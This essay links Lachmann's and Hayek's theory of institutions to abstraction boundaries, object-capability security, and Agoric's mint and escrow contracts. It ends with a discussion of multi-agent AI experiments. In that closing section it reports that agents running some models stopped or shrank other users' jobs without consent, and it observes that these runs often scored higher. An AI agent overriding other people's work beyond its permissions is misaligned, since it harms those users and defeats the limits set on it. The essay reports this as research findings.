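Economists often describe institutions as the "rules of the game". In Liberty Matters' *Demystifying Lachmann* (2018), Tulloh wrote that the phrase might suit fundamental institutions but did not suit secondary ones. Peter Lewin, a former student of Lachmann's, could not see why. In Liberty Matters' *Thoughts on Equilibrium and Weber* (2018), he asked whether particular institutions simply define how the general rules apply in specific cases. He added that the programmers' notion of abstraction was tantalising but hard for an outsider to follow.

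Tulloh replied by distinguishing abstraction layers from abstraction boundaries, as programmers do. A programming language is a layer that hides the physical machine, so everyone who writes in the language can reason about programs without thinking about circuits. Property and contract form a similar layer beneath all trade, and Tulloh was content to call them rules. A boundary separates two objects on the same layer, as a post office counter separates two parties who are both already subject to contract law. Tulloh conceded that one could describe the terms of posting a letter as the rules of a small game, but he thought this obscured how abstraction fits people's plans together. It also made institutions seem to exist before trade begins, when entrepreneurs and their customers create many of them as they trade.

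Lewin had a point, since the terms on which a post office accepts letters are rules. But Claire's bargain with Paul also has rules, because he must deliver the card, she must pay him, and a court could enforce both duties. Since both arrangements have rules, the word "rules" cannot explain why the post office, which serves thousands of purposes, is so much more useful than the bargain, which serves one. That seems a good reason to prefer Tulloh's vocabulary, even if it does not prove the older one wrong. *Different paths for institutional theory* questions the phrase on other grounds. It suggests that a society and its rules are not separate, because people with no rules between them would be a crowd and not a society.

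In Liberty Matters' *Tulloh on Expectations and Institutions* (2018), Lewin called the birthday card example very helpful and asked for many more, but he did not return to the question of rules. His own account of institutions emphasized failure. He thought most business ventures were bound to fail because entrepreneurs bet on incompatible futures, and that good institutions let them fail peacefully, as a football league survives although only one team can win it. Bankruptcy law does this, but it isn't obvious that an interface does, and the birthday card example covers only plans that succeed.

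### How much of this is Lachmann, and how much Hayek?

Tulloh and Miller wanted to show that Lachmann and Hayek had reached similar conclusions from different directions. In 1937 Hayek had described economic equilibrium as a state in which people's plans are compatible, which would require them to foresee one another's actions correctly. By 1973 he was describing a less demanding "abstract order", in which the relationships between the parts persist while the parts change. Every change disappoints somebody, but people then have the best possible chance of forming correct expectations again.

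Tulloh and Miller read Hayek and Lachmann as filling gaps in each other's work. In their reading, Hayek argued for property, the counterpart of encapsulation in programming, and Lachmann saw that people coordinate best when they can ignore most of what the other party to an exchange does. Tulloh added in 2018 that Hayek had thought more about knowledge scattered across space, and Lachmann more about plans that extend into an unknown future.

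The two theories fit together, but Lachmann may not have welcomed the match. In Liberty Matters, Lewin observes that the essays on institutions in Lachmann's book on Weber never mention Hayek, although Hayek had by then published a great deal on the subject. Lewin had also heard from two sources, one of them a letter from Lachmann to Lavoie, that Lachmann did not care for Hayek's work on institutions. Tulloh and Miller say that Lachmann came to suspect Hayek of leaving no room for the active mind. Their account is best taken as a new theory made from parts of two old ones. They acknowledge that they were not the first to notice that abstraction mattered here. Richard Langlois, who later wrote with Lavoie's group on software components, had stressed it in a 1986 essay on Lachmann.

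Lachmann called secondary institutions "frequently mutable" and looked to property and contract for permanence, whereas Tulloh and Miller treat secondary institutions as the hinges, the part that must not move. The two views can be reconciled by considering different spans of time. The terms for posting a letter stay fixed for longer than any one sender's plans, but not for as long as the law of contract. The 2006 chapter allows for such change, describing the "drawing and redrawing of abstraction boundaries" as a neglected part of the market process. Even so, the theory is much better at explaining how a boundary absorbs changes on either side than how the boundary itself changes. Subtyping covers additions, but it doesn't help when banks stop accepting cheques and everyone who had planned to pay by cheque has to do something else.

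The post office is not an ideal model either. Lachmann thought secondary institutions grew mainly out of markets and other spontaneous action, but in most countries a government set up the post office and long protected it from competition. Parcel carriers are a better model, because several firms offer nearly the same service and customers can switch between them. Tulloh has since returned to the subject with two other economists in *Explaining institutional technology* (Potts, Dopfer and Tulloh 2025), which cites the 2006 chapter.

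### When hidden information does harm

Information hiding, which programmers praise, can also cause the hidden-information problems that economists worry about. The boundary that spares Claire from learning about mail sorting also prevents her from seeing whether anyone opens her letters. A carrier may also handle parcels roughly once they are out of sight, which is an example of moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs if customers cannot tell careful carriers from careless ones. They will not pay extra for care, and the careful firms may leave the business.

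Tulloh and Miller had begun to write about the objection before the Lachmann paper was due to appear. Miller and Tulloh (2016), in *Decision Alignment (extended abstract)*, observed that people who study such problems among humans and those who study them among software objects hardly use each other's work, or even the same terms. Economists usually assume that the provider may cheat on purpose, while programmers outside computer security usually assume that it may fail by accident.

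Miller and Tulloh list six things a client can do about either danger: choose the provider carefully, inspect how it works, limit what it can do, explain the request clearly, reward good service, and monitor the results. Someone sending a parcel normally does all of these except inspection, without thinking about it. The customer picks a carrier with a good reputation, gives it access only to the parcel, and writes the address and instructions on the label. The customer then pays, follows the tracking number, and perhaps leaves a rating.

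Even expert inspection can miss bugs. For a 2007 dissertation, Ka-Ping Yee wrote about 400 lines of deliberately simple code for a voting machine. None of the expert reviewers, who included Miller, found all three malicious bugs in it. Testing misses different bugs. A simple test exposes a loop that runs once too often, which a reader can easily overlook. But code that misbehaves only when it receives the number 72374928 will pass almost any test, although a reader may well wonder why the number is there. Miller and Tulloh conclude that several imperfect checks, chosen to cover one another's weaknesses, can protect a client better than one very thorough check.

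This is a reasonable answer, but it qualifies the theory. Tracking numbers, ratings and audits work by revealing some of what the boundary would otherwise hide. Many economic institutions exist to reveal information, and the theory of abstraction boundaries offers no way to decide how much a client should see. Rizzo mentioned a new financial product that seems to carry little risk until a rare, extreme loss damages the financial system. Investors in such a product may be content with the promise of regular payments and ignore where the money comes from, as a good interface allows them to do, even though that is the information they most need.

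Harm can also reach people who are not clients. In a well-protected program, an object can affect another only through messages, whereas a delivery truck affects everyone along its route. *Modularity, Identity, and the Constitutional Diagonal* (Langlois 2022) applies encapsulation and information hiding to society as ways of making people bear the costs they cause, but it concentrates on effects that cross the boundaries anyway. Some of these effects consist only of information. For example, a person may be distressed to learn how the neighbours live, even if no noise or smoke reaches that person's home. A legal system can therefore only approach the encapsulation that a programming language can guarantee.

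### Relying on what nobody promised

Tulloh and Miller write that changes on either side of a boundary will not upset anyone's plans as long as the interface stays the same. But people can also plan around behavior that the interface does not promise. Suppose the post office promises only to deliver letters, but for twenty years they have arrived the next morning. Claire posts her card the day before her mother's birthday. If the post office then starts sorting only every second night to save money, her card arrives late, even though the interface has not changed and the post office still accepts any envelope from any sender to any address.

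Programmers call this problem Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it observably does, whatever its documentation promises. The claim about plans therefore has to be narrower. A hidden change is safe for people who relied on the promise, but may not be safe for those who learned what to expect from experience, as most people do with a post office.

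One could reply that next-day delivery had become part of the interface through long custom. Lachmann might have agreed, since he used the times of collection and delivery as an example of what a letter-writer needs to know. Tulloh's three blanks leave these times out. But if custom can extend the interface, nobody can be sure where it ends, or which practices the post office is free to change, until a change has upset someone. Software designers can sometimes prevent users from relying on a practice by deliberately varying it. For a post office, that would mean delivering some letters late on purpose. The programming language Go does it by varying the order in which a program reads through certain tables, so that no programmer comes to count on one order.

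## How can programs that do not trust each other trade safely?

In *High-Tech Hayekians*, Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh imagined a researcher who wants to process one firm's data with another firm's algorithm on a third firm's computer. The data firm fears that the algorithm will send a copy of its records to the algorithm's owner. The algorithm firm fears that somebody will copy its method, and the computer firm fears that a stranger's program will damage its machine. Lawyers could write contracts to cover these risks, but their fees might exceed the value of the job.

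Encapsulation alone does not solve the problem, because most programming languages let any piece of code open files and connect to the internet. An algorithm that cannot access the inside of the data firm's objects may still read the same records from the disk.

### Permission as possession

Miller and his collaborators settled on object-capabilities. In an object-capability programming language, a reference is a way of finding an object, as in ordinary languages, but it is also the only kind of permission to use that object. A program can get a reference only by creating the object itself or by receiving the reference from a program that already has it. By default, the language gives a program nothing that could affect the outside world.

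The computer firm could therefore run the algorithm with a list of the things it may use. If the list contains only a means of reading the data, the algorithm can work out an answer but cannot contact its maker or erase a disk. This deals with most of what the data firm and the computer firm feared, though a dishonest algorithm could still hide copied records in its answer. The algorithm firm gets the least protection, because object-capabilities only protect programs from one another, and whoever controls a computer can normally inspect the programs on it.

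In 2018, someone took over event-stream, a small, widely used JavaScript module, and added code that stole from users of a bitcoin wallet. The module didn't need access to files or the network, but it had both, as was usual. Kate Sills argued, in an article on Agoric's list of papers, that giving each module only the permissions it needs would have prevented the theft. The list also includes *The Structure of Authority*, in which Miller, Tulloh and Jonathan Shapiro argued more generally that security can't be separated from the rest of a program's design.

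Tulloh returned to the subject in 2013 in *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, written with Miller and the computer scientist Tom Van Cutsem. The paper compares two ways of preventing a tragedy of the commons. A governance strategy keeps outsiders away from a shared resource and regulates how members use it. Most computer systems do this with access control lists, on which an administrator records what each user may do. A property strategy, which object-capabilities follow, divides the resource among owners, who can then trade. Miller and colleagues accept that governance has worked for many shared resources, but argue that it breaks down as users and uses multiply, because administrators cannot keep up with requests for changes.

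### Money that nobody can copy

References work poorly as money because when Alice gives Bob a reference, she keeps her own, and both can use the object. Bob needs to know that Alice can no longer spend the same funds before he considers himself paid. Miller and colleagues therefore had to build an exclusive right out of references that anyone can share.

Programs that do not trust each other can pay each other through a mint, a program that issues one currency. The mint creates purses, which are objects that each hold a balance, and keeps a private table of every purse it has made. Suppose Alice has 100 units in her main purse and wants to buy something from Bob for 10. She gets a new, empty purse from the mint, moves 10 units into it, and sends Bob a reference to it with her order. She does not send a reference to her main purse, because anyone with a reference to a purse can empty it.

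Bob cannot tell whether the purse he received from Alice is real and holds enough money, or whether she kept a reference that would let her take the money back. He therefore has his own purse deposit 10 from hers, and waits for confirmation before he hands over the goods.

To make a deposit, the program first checks that the amount is a non-negative whole number, that the paying purse is in the mint's table, and that the purse's balance covers the amount. A fake purse or one from another mint fails because it is not in the table. The program subtracts 10 from the paying purse's balance and adds 10 to the other only after every check succeeds, so the total stays the same. Alice may still have her reference to the paying purse, but that purse is now empty.

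Bob is safe at this point, but Alice is not, since he could keep her 10 units and send nothing.

### Ten units of money for seven shares

An escrow program removes Alice's risk if the goods are also in purses. Suppose Bob is selling 7 shares in a company, and a separate mint issues the shares. Alice puts 10 units of money in a new purse, and Bob puts 7 shares in another. Each also supplies an empty purse for what they expect to receive.

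The escrow program needs its own purses to hold the money and the shares, but it has no prior knowledge of either mint. If it trusted Alice to supply a genuine money purse, she could supply a counterfeit that confirmed deposits without moving any money, and get the shares for free. If it trusted Bob instead, he could steal the money. Genuine purses from the same mint share one function for making new purses. The program gets this function from Alice's money purse and from Bob's, and continues only if the two are identical. It does the same for the shares.

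The program then tries to move both assets into escrow:

| Stage | Alice | In escrow | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 money | nothing | 7 shares |
| Both deposits succeed | nothing | 10 money, 7 shares | nothing |
| Payout | 7 shares | nothing | 10 money |

Suppose Alice's purse holds only 6 units. Bob's 7 shares go into escrow, but Alice's deposit fails because the money mint will not subtract 10 from 6. The escrow program cancels the swap and returns the shares to Bob, and Alice still has her 6 units.

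A deposit might also hang, neither succeeding nor failing, because a machine can't be reached. Bob can then cancel and get his shares back, unless both deposits have gone through in the meantime. Miller and colleagues designed the program so that a cancellation can only stop the swap. In a simpler version, Alice could have sent a cancellation in a form that counted as a success, and the program might have given her Bob's shares before any money was in escrow.

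The code for the mint and the exchange is 42 lines long. For one-off contracts, Miller and colleagues added a general host that will run any contract. Bob submits the contract's text to the host, receives a single-use token for each side, and passes one to Alice. She sends the host her token and the text she believes she is agreeing to, and the host refuses the token if her text differs from Bob's. As long as Alice trusts the host, she doesn't have to trust Bob's description of the deal.

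### What Alice and Bob still have to trust

The trading programs have to trust the mints, because although no deposit can create money, a mint's owner can do so by opening a new purse with any balance. It also takes a legal system, not just code, to make a share a claim on a real company. The programs must also trust the escrow program, which could keep both assets, and whoever runs the machines, who could change the balances. Miller and colleagues examined only what happens if Alice or Bob cheats while the two mints and the escrow agent behave honestly. They noted that a full analysis would have to consider all combinations.

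Crashes are also a danger because the two payouts take place at different mints. If the escrow machine failed after sending one payout and lost its records, Alice might have the shares while Bob's money stayed in escrow. The design therefore included a layer that saved a program's state after each step and kept resending messages until they arrived, so that a crash would only delay the trade. The paper explained convincingly how to write a safe swap, but in 2013 the platform for running one was unfinished, because that layer did not yet exist for JavaScript and the system beneath it did not encrypt messages between machines.

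Blockchains reduce the need to trust a single machine. Many computers run the same program and must agree on the result, so no single operator can alter a balance. This agreement does not make the program correct or the assets valuable.

### What a program cannot check

A program can easily verify that 7 shares have arrived. Most trade involves promises that are harder to verify, and AMiX, the early online market where Tulloh was a market manager, had to handle them. Its users traded information and consulting services with one another. Morningstar led the engineers who built AMiX, starting in the late 1980s. His *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets* (2020) describes it as possibly the first smart-contracting system.

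Morningstar gives the example of hiring someone to write a blog post for $500, half on agreement and half on delivery by the end of the month. A program can pay the first $250, detect whether a file arrives on time, and pay the rest, but it can't check whether the post is what the customer asked for. AMiX left that judgement to people but made it cheaper by recording the negotiation and the work in a standard form that it could pass to an arbitrator. The parties would usually agree in advance how to handle a disagreement, for instance by allowing a set number of revisions, or a partial payment for work that came on time but disappointed the buyer.

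Sellers of information can't easily let buyers inspect it before paying. A buyer can test-drive a car and give it back, but someone who reads a market report to judge its quality already has what the seller was selling. AMiX could instead show buyers a seller's past reviews and how often the seller had been in disputes. No arrangement of purses would help the researcher in the 1990 example judge the data firm's records before paying for them.

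### Agoric in 2026

Dean Tribble co-designed AMiX's negotiation process and contract, according to Foresight Institute's *The Agoric Approach to Computing*. He later founded Agoric with Miller, Tulloh and others. The company's blockchain runs smart contracts written in a hardened form of JavaScript that descends from the language of the 2013 paper. Other firms have also adopted hardened JavaScript. According to a post on Agoric's site, MetaMask, a widely used cryptocurrency wallet, launched an add-on system built on it. Add-ons are programs written by strangers that run alongside a user's money, so this is close to the use that Miller and colleagues had in mind.

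The company's financial products have a less settled history. In 2025 members of Agoric's forum debated a proposal to wind down Inter Protocol, the lending system behind its dollar-linked currency. Agoric's *2025/2026 Roadmap Update posted* announced a "product-led phase" built around Ymax, an application for managing money across several blockchains. In August 2026 Agoric's *$16M Is Deployed Through Ymax* reported that customers had deployed more than $16 million through the application while it was still in early-access testing. One of the large customers was already an investor in Agoric, so the total is weaker evidence of outside demand than it looks. Ymax helps people seek a return on digital dollars, which has little to do with the processor auctions and storage rent proposed in 1988.

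### AI agents as traders

Tulloh and his co-authors ended the 2013 paper with the hope that electronic rights would support new forms of cooperation among "computational agents". Their examples were ordinary programs, which carry out terms people have already agreed on. AI agents can also negotiate the terms.

In a talk for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, Miller described civilization as a superintelligent ecosystem that emerges from people cooperating through institutions. The summary in Foresight Institute's *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems* adds that the infrastructure for this cooperation is extremely insecure. The institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, proposes extending voluntary cooperation to AIs with many different goals. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) criticised the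 book as very optimistic about AIs being cooperative.

Others now make a similar case from economics. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, argues that AI is sharply reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. Coase used these costs to explain why firms exist. Obadia envisions agents that faithfully do all this for people. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* likewise describes advanced AI as a vast ecology of personal agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more cautious, and treat what institutions such markets might need as an open question for economists.

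### When each user has a separate agent

Easy negotiation has not been enough in experiments so far. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios across four settings in which users' requests competed for something shared. The teams produced worse results for the group in all four settings.

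In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all their AI jobs. Coordinators running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams of agents achieved 30 per cent when the agents could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. Larger teams did worse, and their low scores were especially closely associated with spending on jobs that never finished.

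This can happen without any theft. Suppose ten agents share a budget of 100 tokens, and each has a job that needs 20 tokens and is worthless until it is finished. If all ten start and draw equally, each gets 10 tokens and no job finishes, even though every agent had permission to draw on the budget. Object-capabilities can determine who may use a shared resource, and a mint can ensure that payments are genuine, but neither limits total use to what the resource can supply.

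Property could help here. If each agent owned 10 of the tokens, five could sell their share to the other five, and five jobs would finish. Somebody would first have to divide the budget, though, and the buyers would need something to pay with. Google's administrators do this in its internal chip market when they hand out credits. The results from Paliskara and colleagues are evidence against the idea that agents will sort out a shared resource merely because they can talk. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The results are not evidence against agoric markets, because the agents had neither private shares of the budget nor prices.

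Security can conflict with good results for the group. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running Opus 5 never did. An object-capability design would prevent this by letting each agent control only its own jobs. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because some of the stopped jobs were worth less than the ones that replaced them. The object-capability design would be fairer to the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk, but the group might do worse unless agents could pay each other to stop or shrink jobs.

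The remedies that Paliskara and colleagues tested are forms of governance, in the 2013 paper's terms. A team leader told to rank jobs by value raised the Claude teams' results above the coordinator's with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. This fits the argument that governance weakens as numbers grow, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. In a simulated clinic, agents had to move routine appointments to find same-day slots for urgent patients. Explicitly telling them to do this, and to act on information from other callers, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator's rate was 84.3 per cent.

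The clinic is also some evidence against the idea that dispersed knowledge is the main obstacle. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, one of the agents had all the facts by the end of the run, but no agent had made the booking.

A technique from smart contracts would have helped when agents placed group orders. If a user asked for only a side dish, for example, that user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order had often not received it by checkout. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the rule. The contract host of 2013 similarly waits for every party's terms to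 arrive before it runs a contract.

Another weakness of agents built on the same model is that they may all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running Gemini, with every agent given the same information, completed about five on average. When each agent also received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number made little difference. Hayek's users of tin respond differently to a higher price because their circumstances differ. Nine copies of one model with identical information lack those differences, so even a correct price could lead them all to respond identically, unless the market counted their orders before it settled.

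A coordinator avoids many of these problems, but every user has to show it their requests and trust it to rank them fairly. Researchers who share a laboratory's budget might well agree to that. The firms in the 1990 example would have more reason to refuse, because an agent with access to both the data and the algorithm could copy either one.
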